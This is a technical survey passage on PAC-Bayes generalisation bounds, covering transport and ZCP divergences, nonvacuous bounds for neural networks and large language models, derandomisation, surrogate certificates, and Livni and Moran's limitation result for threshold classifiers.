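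Wasserstein distances may also be easier to use in training. Viallard, Haddouche and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning via Wasserstein-Based High Probability Generalisation Bounds* that the KL term can behave erratically and fail to capture the geometry of a learning problem. They built learning algorithms that minimise Wasserstein terms instead. In *Wasserstein PAC-Bayes Learning*, Haddouche and Guedj try to explain generalisation using optimisation guarantees.

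*Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Beck, Ochs and Fadili, 2026) extends the approach to any cost of moving probability. If the squared gaps of two predictors differ by at most C times the cost of moving between them, C times the total transport cost replaces the KL term. For linear regression with squared loss, C shrinks like 1/n and does not depend on the number of weights. At delta = 0.05, with weights and inputs of length at most 1 and outputs of absolute value at most 0.4, a Wasserstein distance of 0.3 adds as much to this bound as a KL divergence of about 18 would add to the square-root bound.

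The extension to powers p > 1 of the distance is much more restrictive, because it requires the loss to change by at most a constant times the distance to the power p. On a continuous range of weights, only a constant loss meets this condition, because the slope would have to be zero everywhere. The theorem can still apply to a grid of separate weights, but its C shrinks like 1/sqrt(n), so the transport part of the gap shrinks only like n^(-1/4).

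In one experiment, Amit and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, froze all but its last layer, and moved a Gaussian posterior step by step from the prior's centre towards a trained classifier. The KL bound was tighter for the first 80% of the distance, and the transport bounds were tighter after that. For Gaussians of equal width, KL grows with the square of the distance between their centres, while the Wasserstein distance grows only in proportion to it. They knew of no published value for a constant in the transport and total variation bounds, so the crossing point depends on the value chosen for it. In a second experiment, on regression with two weights, the KL bound was tighter for wide Gaussians and the transport bounds for narrow ones.

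One can also keep the divergence but compute it on a representation of the weights instead of the weights themselves. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves every prediction unchanged, but the KL divergence between weight distributions can still change. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) maps the weights to a representation that can remove such differences and compares the prior P and posterior Q there. The mapping can never increase an f-divergence, and the approach also works for Wasserstein distances, but the resulting divergence is usually harder to compute.

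### Average guarantees and guarantees for single events

A bound on the gap averaged over samples is weaker than the bounds above. *Tighter expected generalization error bounds via Wasserstein distance* (2021) gives average bounds and notes that Markov's inequality can convert them to high-probability bounds, but these grow as 1/delta, where delta is the allowed probability of failure. If the size of the gap averages 1 percentage point over samples, the conversion guarantees only that the gap is below 20 points with probability at least 95%. The paper left high-probability Wasserstein and total variation bounds to future work, and Amit and colleagues later proved them for problems with uniform convergence.

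Two more recent papers change the measure of one event instead of a whole average. In Guan and colleagues' bound, mentioned earlier, the event is that a predictor violates its test-set bound. Their experiment used 50 random linear classifiers, a uniform prior and between 100 and 1,600 examples. The Rényi and Hellinger versions were tighter than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound throughout. The chi-squared version replaces log(2 sqrt(n)/delta) with 2 log(1/delta), so at their delta of 0.025 its formula is smaller than the PAC-Bayes-kl formula above 400 examples.

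Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, studied how much an event's probability can rise between two distributions. If the event has probability b under P and a under Q, then

D_f(Q||P) ≥ b f(a/b) + (1 - b) f((1 - a)/(1 - b)),

because reducing each distribution to a yes-or-no answer cannot increase the divergence. They solve this for a in a range of divergences, and show that it is at least as tight as the change-of-measure formula restricted to yes-or-no functions. One case is the hockey-stick divergence E_γ, the average under P of x - γ wherever x exceeds γ. It gives a ≤ γb + E_γ.

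Suppose an event has probability 0.1% under the prior in the Gaussian example. The table shows the resulting limits on its probability under the posterior, with the best γ used for the hockey-stick divergence.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 13% | 74% |
| Chi-squared | 4.2% | no limit below 100% |
| Hockey-stick | 1.8% | 46% |

Some other divergences are clearly better than KL for a single event, but this advantage doesn't carry over to Liu and colleagues' PAC-Bayes bound. That bound covers one fixed learning algorithm and uses its oracle prior, which a learner can't compute. Its formula also puts log(1/delta) and the divergence outside the square root. With n = 1,000, delta = 0.05 and the divergence from the σ = 0.3 column, it allows 12.5 points at order 2, against 6.2 for the square-root KL bound. Liu and colleagues say the tightness of their bounds for practical algorithms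 still needs numerical study. They also acknowledge several mistakes in the PAC-Bayes part of an earlier version.

### A divergence that is better than KL

Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, proved a high-probability bound whose divergence can be much smaller than KL and is never much larger. They named it the ZCP divergence after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, who had used a similar quantity to analyse online learning. With x = q/p and a positive constant c, it is

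D_ZCP(Q||P; c) = average under P of |x - 1| × sqrt(log(1 + c²(x - 1)²)).

Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 - 2 delta, for all sample sizes n and all Q,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + [sqrt(2) × D_ZCP(Q||P; sqrt(2n)/delta) + 2 + sqrt(log(2 sqrt(n)/delta))]/sqrt(n).

The proof splits the average gap under Q into the average gap under P and the average under P of (x - 1) × gap, where x is the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density. The first part does not depend on the posterior, so an ordinary concentration inequality covers it. The second part adds to the bound only where the two densities differ, because x - 1 is zero wherever they agree.

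Kuzborskij and colleagues bound the second part by applying the general recipe with f*(y) = delta × exp(y²/(4n)), where y is n times the gap. The matching f produces the ZCP divergence. The exponential is at most the wealth of the best fixed betting strategy in hindsight, and the coin-betting argument described earlier bounds the average of that wealth under the prior for all sample sizes at once.

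To compare the ZCP divergence with KL, note that log(1 + c²(x - 1)²) is at most log(1 + c²) + log(1 + (x - 1)²). Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the part without c then gives

D_ZCP ≤ 2 sqrt(2 × TV × KL) + 2 TV sqrt(log(1 + c²)).

(The paper prints a last term about half as large, which is too small for the Gaussian pair at σ = 0.3.) The gap is therefore of order sqrt((KL × TV + log(sqrt(n)/delta))/n). Since TV is at most 1, this is worse than the square-root KL bound by at most a constant factor.

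It is strictly better when a small part of the posterior contributes most of the KL divergence. Suppose there are two predictors and the posterior gives the first a probability p that is exp(1/p²) times its prior probability. The KL divergence is then about 1/p and TV is about p, so their product stays near 1 however small p is. The opening example is the case p = 0.01, where the KL divergence is about 100. The paper gives a similar example with Gaussians, in which the posterior mixes the prior with a Gaussian 1/p times as wide, which gets a small weight p.

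### What the better divergence is worth on small samples

The constants in the theorem are large. For widely separated Gaussians, the ZCP divergence adds about 2.8 times as much to the gap as KL does in the square-root bound. For the Gaussian pair at n = 1,000, with a total failure probability of 0.05, the ZCP bound on the gap is 29 percentage points at σ = 0.3 and 49 at σ = 0.1, compared with 6.2 and 7.6 for the KL bound. At σ = 0.01, the ZCP bound is vacuous.

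Even when the posterior equals the prior, the ZCP bound allows a gap of 15 percentage points between training and true error at n = 1,000 and 82 points at n = 30, compared with 6 and 30 for the square-root KL bound. At n = 30, the ZCP bound can be tighter than the square-root KL bound only when the KL divergence is above 34, where both bounds are too loose to be useful.

Kuzborskij and colleagues also derived a version that uses kl as the comparison function and can reach fast rates. It multiplies the ZCP divergence by roughly the square root of a Rényi divergence and has larger log terms. With 30 examples, no errors and Q = P, it bounds the risk at 42%, compared with 16% for the PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

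At n = 1,000, the first ZCP bound is tighter than the KL bound on the paper's Gaussian example if p is 0.001. The KL divergence is then 500, and the KL bound allows a gap of 50 points, compared with 19 for ZCP. However, there is an easier way to handle such a posterior. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for all posteriors at once, so one can apply the KL bound to the 99.9% of the posterior that is just the prior and assume the largest possible gap for the remaining 0.1%. This allows a gap of 6.1 points.

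The new divergence has its clearest advantage on large samples, because the ZCP term shrinks as n grows, while setting aside a share p of the posterior adds p to the bound at every sample size. Suppose that n is 1,000,000 and the posterior puts 2% of its probability on a predictor so unlikely under the prior that the KL divergence is 1,000. The ZCP bound then allows a generalisation gap of 1.4 percentage points, while the KL bound allows 2.2, whether or not the 2% is set aside.

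Kuzborskij and colleagues leave open whether their bounds can be improved and whether any PAC-Bayes bound is optimal. Smaller constants would be the most useful improvement for small samples.

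## How close do the bounds come to the true error of neural networks?

Neural networks are a hard case for any generalisation bound because they often have more weights than training examples. Classical bounds depend on the largest number of examples that a family of predictors could label in every possible way. For a neural network, that number is usually at least the number of weights, so the bounds stay vacuous until there are more examples than weights. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed what they believed were the first nonvacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples.

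### Optimising the bound itself

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They trained several networks with SGD, then searched near each solution for a Gaussian posterior with a low PAC-Bayes bound. The bounds hold with probability 0.965.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Divergence | Bound | Test error, randomised network | Test error, SGD network |
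|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Two of 300 units | 326,000 | 5,791 | 17.0% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | over 100% | 50.3% | 50.8% |

The bounds are about five to six times the error they bound, and a held-out test set would have given a bound of about 3%. But they are well below the 50% error of random guessing, and they grow slowly with the size of the network. The bound is vacuous for random labels, as it should be, because no predictor can do better than chance on them.

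John Langford and Rich Caruana had tried a similar approach in 2001 on networks with two hidden units. They tested how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about one percentage point, and used the results to set the widths of the posterior. This fails in a large network, where almost any single weight can change without effect, so testing weights one at a time doesn't show how much noise they tolerate together. Dziugaite and Roy instead trained the centre and width of the posterior for every weight. At each step they added random noise to the weights, then adjusted the centres and widths to lower the square-root bound, with a smooth loss in place of the error rate. They trained with the square-root form because it still has a useful slope when the bound is above 100%. For the final number they used the kl form, which gave 16.1% for the first network, where the square-root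 form would have given about 24.5%.

The method also depended on wide posteriors. Dziugaite and Roy suspected that SGD finds flat minima, which are solutions surrounded by a large region of weights that work almost as well. In such a region the posterior can be nearly as wide as the prior, which keeps the width part of the divergence small. In the first network, the noise raised the training error from 0.1% to 2.8%, and the divergence was only about 0.011 per weight.

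The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights, which don't depend on the data. SGD usually ends close to these weights. A prior centred on zero would have been much worse, because the first network's initial weights have a squared length of about 580. At the prior variance from which the search began (about 0.0025), they would add roughly 117,000 to the divergence. Dziugaite and Roy chose the prior's variance from a grid fixed beforehand, which added only about 12.

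### From a short description to a small divergence

A network that one can describe in few bits also has a small divergence from a suitable prior. Suppose a code, fixed before seeing the data, turns each network h into a string of len(h) bits. Let the prior give h a probability proportional to m(len(h)) × 2^(-len(h)), where m is any distribution over lengths. There are at most 2^L strings of length L, so these numbers sum to at most 1. For a posterior that sits on one network, the divergence is then

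KL(Q||P) ≤ len(h) × log 2 - log m(len(h)).

Each bit of code length adds 0.69 to the divergence. The last term is small, about 50 even if m spreads its probability evenly over 2^72 code lengths. The result is the Occam's razor bound, with the code setting each hypothesis's share of delta.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this to standard compression methods. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network with 431,000 weights, on the 60,000 MNIST digits, removed all but 1.5% of the weights, and rounded the rest to a few shared values. The compressed network took 8.1 KiB. They then added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, which hardly changed the error rate. Because the network didn't need exact weights, a prior that spread its probability around the shared values reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB, or about 0.85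 bits per training image. The resulting bound on the true error was 46%.

Zhou and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and compressed a network designed for mobile phones, with roughly 1.3 million weights, to an effective size of 350 KiB. The bound on its error was 96.5%. Random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is informative in principle, but it is far above the pruned network's 40% error on validation images. They estimated that a sharp bound would need an effective size of about 30 KiB.

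Four years later, Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further by training them in a small random subspace. They wrote the weights as θ0 + Pw, where θ0 is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a short vector. Only w needs describing, because anyone can regenerate θ0 and P from the same random numbers. They rounded the entries of w to a few learned values during training and used a code that gives common values fewer bits. They also chose the length of w for each dataset, so that easy problems could have shorter descriptions than hard ones.

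For MNIST, the compressed size of the network fell from 6.23 KB to 0.38 KB, about 0.05 bits per training image, and the error bound fell from 46% to 11.6%. The same method gave bounds of 32.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered the bound from 58.2% to 35.1% on CIFAR-10 and to 81.3% on CIFAR-100.

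On ImageNet itself, the compressed size fell to 46.3 KB but the bound fell only to about 94%, so the compressed network must have misclassified nearly three quarters of its training images. Those errors make up most of the bound. The method had reduced the complexity penalty but made the network less accurate.

Lotfi and colleagues also used the bounds to compare ways of training. On MNIST, the bound was 11.55% for SGD and 11.20% for gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. On CIFAR-10, the bounds for one network were 74.7% and 75.3% respectively. They concluded that the randomness of SGD is not necessary to explain why networks generalise. When they shuffled the labels, every bound was 100%.

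### Learned priors on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues returned to training a Gaussian posterior by minimising the bound in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020). They compared several bounds as training objectives and often learned the centre of the prior from part of the data. Their fully connected MNIST network had two hidden layers of 600 units, which implies about 838,000 weights, although Ujváry's dissertation gives 1.2 million. The bound was the 31.6% discussed earlier when the prior was centred on random weights. It fell to 2.79%, with a test error of 2.02%, when they trained the prior on half of the images and computed the bound on the other 30,000.

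They computed every final bound by inverting the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality. One can't easily train on that inverse, so they used three explicit forms as objectives. Two were the square-root bound and the version of the linear bound that holds for all beta at once. The third was a quadratic bound, based on the inequality kl(q, p) ≥ (p - q)²/(2p) for q < p, which is tighter than Pinsker's when p is below one quarter. Write B for the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Solving for the risk gives

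R(Q) ≤ [sqrt(r(Q) + B/2) + sqrt(B/2)]².

For the fully connected network with the learned prior, the quadratic form gives a bound of about 2.9% and the square-root form 4.6%. The table shows the final kl bounds after training on each objective. The CIFAR-10 network had 15 layers and about 13 million weights, and its prior used 70% of the 50,000 training images.

| Network and prior | Trained on quadratic form | Trained on linear form | Trained on square-root form |
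|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random starting weights | 31.55% | 32.75% | 33.04% |
| MNIST, learned prior | 2.79% | 3.54% | 2.84% |
| CIFAR-10, learned prior | 18.06% | 21.21% | 16.67% |

The quadratic objective was best on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the square-root objective gave the lowest bound, probably because it penalises the divergence heavily. Its posterior had a divergence of 0.0003 per example, compared with 0.0133 for the linear objective. The linear objective had a lower test error, 14.4% against 14.8%, but its bound was 4.5 points higher.

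These bounds look close to the test error, but a held-out test of the prior's central network would have given a closer bound. The next table compares the two methods at the same failure probability of 0.035, assuming that this network has the same error rate on the images left for the bound as on the test set.

| Network | Images left for the bound | PAC-Bayes bound | Binomial tail bound on the prior's network |
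|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 15,000 | 16.7% | 15.4% |

As in the earlier cases, the posterior barely improved on the learned prior. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for CIFAR-10. It also derives new explicit relaxations of Maurer's bound and presents them as the tightest in closed form. These relaxations could improve training, but the bounds they give can't be lower than the one from inverting the kl bound directly.

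Bounds from learned priors changed little after 2020. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues combined learned priors with compression and got error bounds of 1.4% on MNIST and 16.6% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as before. They also got a bound of 44.4% on CIFAR-100.

### Large language models

A language model predicts the next token of a text, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, because that probability can be close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, limited the loss by mixing a little of the uniform distribution over all tokens into each prediction. A useful bound must be lower than the loss from uniform guessing, which is about 15 bits per token for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

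SubLoRA compresses models by building on LoRA, which changes each large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. SubLoRA generates those thin matrices from a vector with fewer entries than they have. This compression gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including models with nearly a billion weights. Larger models had better bounds.

These bounds treated each document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on one another. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, noted that the earlier bounds became vacuous above a billion weights and that the compressed models wrote poor text. They used a martingale argument to count tokens instead of documents. Given the preceding text, the difference between a token's actual and expected loss averages to zero.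 Sums of these differences concentrate around zero almost as well as sums of independent ones.

Suppose someone stores 70 billion weights at 2 bits each and has a trillion tokens of text in a billion documents. The description takes 140 billion bits, so the divergence is about 97 billion nats. That is 97 per document, which makes the bound vacuous, but only 0.097 per token, which leaves a gap of about 22% of the range of the loss. Counting tokens instead of documents therefore means the models need far less compression. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos reported non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, including models that people use in practice.

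Because it relies on the martingale argument, the 2024 bound limits only the expected loss on a new next token following contexts already in the training text. This is a weaker guarantee than one for entirely new documents. The 2026 bounds for language-model judges cover only what a model learns after pretraining.

### What it costs to certify a single network

Most people deploy one network with fixed weights, but a Gaussian PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network that redraws its weights for each input. The fixed network at the centre of the posterior is often more accurate. In the experiment with random starting weights and a bound of 31.6%, the randomised network had a test error of 9.2% and the central one 5.6%, but the bound does not apply to the central one. The compression bounds can apply to a single network, but only the compressed one.

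A disintegrated bound covers one network drawn from the posterior. Paul Viallard and colleagues developed a general framework for such bounds in 2021. The simplest kind changes one step of the original proof. The average under Q of (p/q) × exp(n kl(r(h), R(h))) is at most the average under P of exp(n kl(r(h), R(h))), because multiplying by p/q undoes the change from P to Q. The rest of the proof is the same as before and gives, with probability at least 1 - delta over both the sample and the draw of h,

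kl(r(h), R(h)) ≤ [log(q(h)/p(h)) + log(2 sqrt(n)/delta)]/n.

For two Gaussians of equal width, the log ratio has a mean equal to the KL divergence and a standard deviation of sqrt(2 KL). Dziugaite and Roy's first network has a divergence of 5,144, so the standard deviation is about 101. One draw in twenty would raise their 16.1% bound by at least about 0.3 percentage points.

So the bound can be only slightly looser, but the guarantee is weaker in other ways. It covers one draw from one posterior, so drawing many networks and keeping the best requires a union bound. The certified network also still contains the noise, which nearly doubled the test error of Dziugaite and Roy's first network, from 1.8% to 3.4%.

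Margin bounds cover the central network directly. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and a prediction is wrong if its margin is negative. The method of Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues keeps only the posterior draws whose scores stay within γ/4 of the central network's scores on every possible input, so their margins differ from the central network's by less than γ/2. If the central network errs on an input, every remaining draw has a margin below γ/2 there. Applying PAC-Bayes to these draws therefore bounds the central network's risk, provided that every training example on which the central network's margin is γ or less counts as an error. However, the noise must be small enough to leave every score nearly unchanged, which forces the posterior to be narrow and the divergence to be large. Zhou and colleagues listed the resulting bound as vacuous on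 MNIST.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, found the exact cost of moving from the randomised network to the central one. Let c be the network at the mean of the posterior. A bound on R(Q) becomes a bound on R(c) if we replace r(Q) with r(c) and add

[R(c) - R(Q)] - [r(c) - r(Q)].

The first bracket is how much removing the noise changes the error on new data, and the second is how much it changes the error on the sample. Dziugaite and Roy's first network indicates the likely size of the extra term, because its SGD solution lies close to the centre of the posterior. Removing the noise lowers the test error by 1.6 points and the training error by 2.7, so the extra term is about 1.1 points.

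The learner can't compute the first bracket, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the extra term for all central networks within a given distance of the origin. Their limit shrinks like 1/sqrt(n), whereas the extra term in some earlier margin bounds didn't shrink with more data. The limit is also smaller when there is less noise or the loss is flatter around the centre, but reducing the noise raises the distance part of the divergence, which grows like the inverse square of the noise's standard deviation. The proof also requires a smooth loss, and the error on each example is either 0 or 1. A guarantee on errors therefore has to use a smooth loss that is never below the error, such as a rescaled logistic loss, and this adds slack.

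### Certified surrogates

Another way to certify an ordinary network is to compare it with a simpler predictor that already has a good bound. If f is the network and h is the simpler predictor, or surrogate, f can err only if h errs or the two disagree. So

R(f) ≤ R(h) + probability that f and h disagree.

Disagreement doesn't depend on the correct labels, so one can measure it on unlabelled examples that weren't used in training. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, built such certificates with surrogates based on PAC-Bayes, model compression and sample compression. In sample compression, the learner can rebuild the surrogate from a small part of the training data, and the bound uses its error on the rest. If the surrogate depends on 500 of 60,000 images, allowing for every possible choice of 500 adds about 0.05 per remaining image to the bound's complexity term.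 They tested the method on image networks and on language models that classify Amazon reviews.

The main advantage is that the network can be any size and trained in any way. But its certificate can't be lower than the surrogate's error, even if the network is much more accurate. Suppose the surrogate errs on 10% of inputs and the network on 5%. They must disagree on at least 5%, so the certificate is at least 10% + 5% = 15%, however much data there is.

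*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a surrogate bound of 17.4% for ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.8%. The paper's own method, which doesn't use PAC-Bayes or any measure of the weights, lowers the bound for the same kind of network to 13.0%, with a test error of 4.7%.

They split the training data into five parts and trained five extra networks, each on all but one part. Each extra network's surrogate is a nearest-neighbour rule, which labels an image using the training images with the most similar values in the network's last hidden layer. The certificate is the sum of upper limits on the rule's error on the part left out, the rule's disagreement with the extra network on the same part, and the extra network's disagreement with the final network on unlabelled images. The table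 below gives the best results, with a total failure probability of 0.05. The last column shows what a binomial tail bound would give for the final network on the 10,000 labelled test images.

| Dataset and network | Training images | Certificate | Test error | Held-out test bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 60,000 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 50,000 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
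| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 50,000 | 44.6% | 19.4% | 20.1% |

Göring and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 result as the first non-vacuous certificate they know of for that dataset. Lotfi and colleagues had already reported a bound as low, 44.4%, in 2022, but it covered a compressed network.

The nearest-neighbour rule makes the certificate looser. The left-out data has labels, so one could test the extra network on it directly. The network's error there can't exceed the rule's error plus the rule's disagreement with the network, so the direct test always gives a limit at least as low. Göring and colleagues use the rule because they want to find out where a network's errors come from, which a direct test wouldn't show. For example, when they widened a ResNet-18 step by step, the rule's error fell steadily. The network's disagreement with the rule rose sharply near the width at which the network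 could just fit its training data, and this accounted for the temporary rise in test error.

They also measured how much noise a trained network tolerates, which helps explain why Gaussian posteriors have large divergences. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy fell to 67%, but a nearest-neighbour rule applied to the same noisy network was still right 84% of the time. The last layer, which turns the hidden values into an answer, was the most fragile. A Gaussian posterior has to be narrow enough for that layer to keep working, and a narrower posterior has a larger divergence.

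## Are there learnable problems for which PAC-Bayes bounds stay vacuous?

In most cases so far, a better prior, a better posterior or more data would have tightened the bound. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, found a very simple problem on which none of these can be relied on to help.

The inputs are whole numbers. A threshold classifier picks a cut-off k and labels every number up to k negative and every larger number positive. Some threshold labels all the data correctly, and the learner has to find a cut-off close to it.

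This problem is easy to learn. Suppose the learner picks any cut-off that fits its training examples. Its risk can exceed 25% only if the sample contains no examples from the quarter of the probability nearest the true cut-off on one side or the other. With n examples, this has probability at most 2 × 0.75^n, or 0.8% for n = 19. So 19 examples give a risk of at most 25% with 99% confidence, however many numbers there are.

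### The theorem

Take any learning algorithm that turns n examples into a posterior Q, and any number K, however large. Livni and Moran proved that there is a data distribution, which some threshold labels perfectly, such that for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

KL(Q||P) > K or R(Q) > 1/4.

On at least one in 16 samples, either the divergence is too large for the bound to be informative or the learner errs more than 25% of the time.

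The prior is chosen last, so the failure holds even for an oracle prior that depends on the data distribution, which no real learner knows. The distribution is chosen after the algorithm, so it can be tailored to that algorithm's weaknesses, and no single distribution defeats every algorithm. PAC-Bayes works well if the distribution of the inputs is known. We can place 11 cut-offs at the 0th, 10th, 20th and later percentiles, up to the 100th. Every threshold then agrees with one of them on about 95% of inputs or more, and with a uniform prior over the 11 cut-offs the divergence is at most log 11 ≈ 2.4.

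### Why no prior is good enough

Catoni's monograph, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), works out bounds for thresholds on measurements between 0 and 1, using a uniform prior over cut-offs. Suppose the posterior is uniform over all cut-offs that give the same answers on the training points. These cut-offs fill the gap between two neighbouring training points, so its KL divergence from the prior is log(1/length of the gap). A gap of 0.02 gives a divergence of 3.9. If all the data lie within an interval of length 10^-100, the divergence is at least 230. Another prior could give that interval more probability, but there are 10^100 non-overlapping intervals of that length, and no prior can give much probability to each.

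A prior that depends on the distribution can concentrate on the right interval, so making the divergence large requires data spread over many scales. Suppose the inputs are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., 2^-B, all equally likely, with the true cut-off in the middle of the list. A posterior that is uniform over the gap puts most of its mass just below the smallest positive example. That example could be any of roughly B/n powers of two, and each leads to a different posterior. The best prior has to cover them all, so the divergence grows like log(B/n).

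The learner could instead spread its posterior evenly over the powers of two in the gap. That works here but fails on inputs whose exponents double, such as 2^-1, 2^-2, 2^-4 and 2^-8. Each such fix fails on some other distribution, although each one slows the growth of the divergence by one more logarithm.

Livni and Moran used Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. They showed that for any algorithm, there is a large set of numbers on which its predictions depend almost entirely on the order and labels of the examples rather than their sizes. The hard distribution is uniform over this set, with the true cut-off in the middle.

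On such a set, the probability of a positive answer can change noticeably only at a training example. A learner that predicts well must go from mostly negative to mostly positive answers, so this probability jumps by an amount of order 1/n at one of its n examples. Moving that example moves the jump. One can locate the jump by drawing enough predictors from the posterior, so different positions give clearly different posteriors, and a fixed prior can't be close to most of them. The resulting divergence between posterior and prior is at least of order 1/n² times the logarithm of the number of positions, up to smaller factors.

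### How much the theorem rules out

The regular set can be far smaller than the full set of inputs. With N possible inputs and n examples, the proof guarantees a regular set whose size is the n-fold logarithm of N, divided by (40n)^(3n). With two examples, log log N must exceed 80^6, or about 262 billion, for the guaranteed set to contain even one input. For 64-bit inputs, log log N is 3.8, so the theorem has no direct consequence for inputs stored at ordinary precision.

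Livni and Moran call this weak dependence on N probably the biggest caveat. For N possible inputs, their result only shows that the sample size must grow at least as fast as log* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm before the result falls below 1. For 64-bit numbers that is 4. They left open whether samples of roughly that size are enough for a useful PAC-Bayes bound.

According to the NeurIPS meta-review (2020) of Livni and Moran's paper, reviewers objected that it used a loose form of the bound and that classifying points on a line has little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's tighter bound can fail too, and that their result applies to any class containing the one-dimensional thresholds, such as linear classifiers in higher dimensions. Their point about tightness holds more generally, because even the shortened kl bound approaches 100% as the divergence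 per example grows.

The key assumption is that the prior does not depend on the sample. A learner can therefore avoid the problem by splitting its data, as described earlier.

The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, learns thresholds quickly, so no algorithm with an informative PAC-Bayes bound for every threshold problem can match it on all of them. Livni and Moran took this as evidence that a learner can generalise without being biased towards any prior in the PAC-Bayes sense.

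Bounds that use no prior can also fail. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) studies bounds that may depend on the learning algorithm. In its example, the label is a weighted sum of the inputs modulo 11, and the learner has no more examples than there are weights. Any two different sets of weights give different labels on 10/11 of all inputs. A learner that returns a set of weights therefore has an error of either zero or 91%, and any single estimate is at least 45 percentage points away from one of these values. For some algorithms that do well on the distributions they are built for, no estimate comes within 45 points of the true error with probability above 0.6.

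### Hiding the sample among extra points

Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, avoided the thresholds problem by letting the prior depend on the training examples in a limited way. They paired each training example with a "ghost" example, an imaginary extra draw from the same distribution. The prior may depend on all n pairs but not on which member of each pair is the training example.

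The proof remains valid because coin flips now supply the randomness that the random sample supplied before. With the 2n points held fixed, a fair coin decides which member of each pair goes into the training sample. The prior is fixed before the coins are flipped. For any fixed predictor, the difference between its losses on the ghost and training examples is a sum of terms with random signs, so it averages to zero. The change-of-measure step then works as before. Averaging over the ghost examples turns the loss on them into the risk.

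For thresholds, suppose the learner places its cut-off at the largest negative training example, or at zero if there is none. Once we know the 2n points, only 2n + 1 cut-offs are possible. A uniform prior over them gives a divergence of log(2n + 1), which is 4.6 for n = 50 and 7.6 for n = 1,000, and does not depend on N, the number of possible inputs. With an ordinary prior, even the oracle prior, the same learner's average divergence on N equally likely numbers is about log(N/n) + 1. For n = 50, that is 11 if N is a million and 227 if N is 10^100.

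The same idea covers every class with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have dimension 1 because they can give one number either label, but no threshold makes the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative. A class of dimension d can label 2n points in at most about (2n)^d ways, and Grünwald and colleagues proved that some learner with the lowest possible training error has a divergence of at most d log(2n). The result doesn't hold for every such learner, because many predictors may agree on the training points and the learner has to choose among them consistently.

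They also proved that if a learner can rebuild its predictor from k of its training examples, the new divergence is at most k log(2n) for any class. Even for an arbitrary deterministic learner, whose ordinary divergence can be infinite, the new divergence is at most n log 2, because the n coin flips can select at most 2^n training samples.

The part of the new bound that depends on the divergence can also shrink faster than in ordinary bounds. For thresholds with labels flipped at random at a constant rate, it falls like log n/n rather than sqrt(log n/n). The high-probability version still has a term of order 1/sqrt(n), because even a single fixed predictor's empirical risk fluctuates by that much.

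However, the constants are poor. For thresholds with noise-free labels, the version that holds on average limits the risk to about 29 × log(2n + 1)/n, which stays above 1 until n is about 170. At delta = 0.05, the high-probability version contains a term of about 519/sqrt(n), which stays above 1 until n is about 269,000. The direct argument for thresholds shows with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 7.1% after 50 examples. For many other problems, the bound also depends on quantities the learner can't observe, such as how strongly the Bernstein condition holds. Grünwald and colleagues left a fully computable version to future work.

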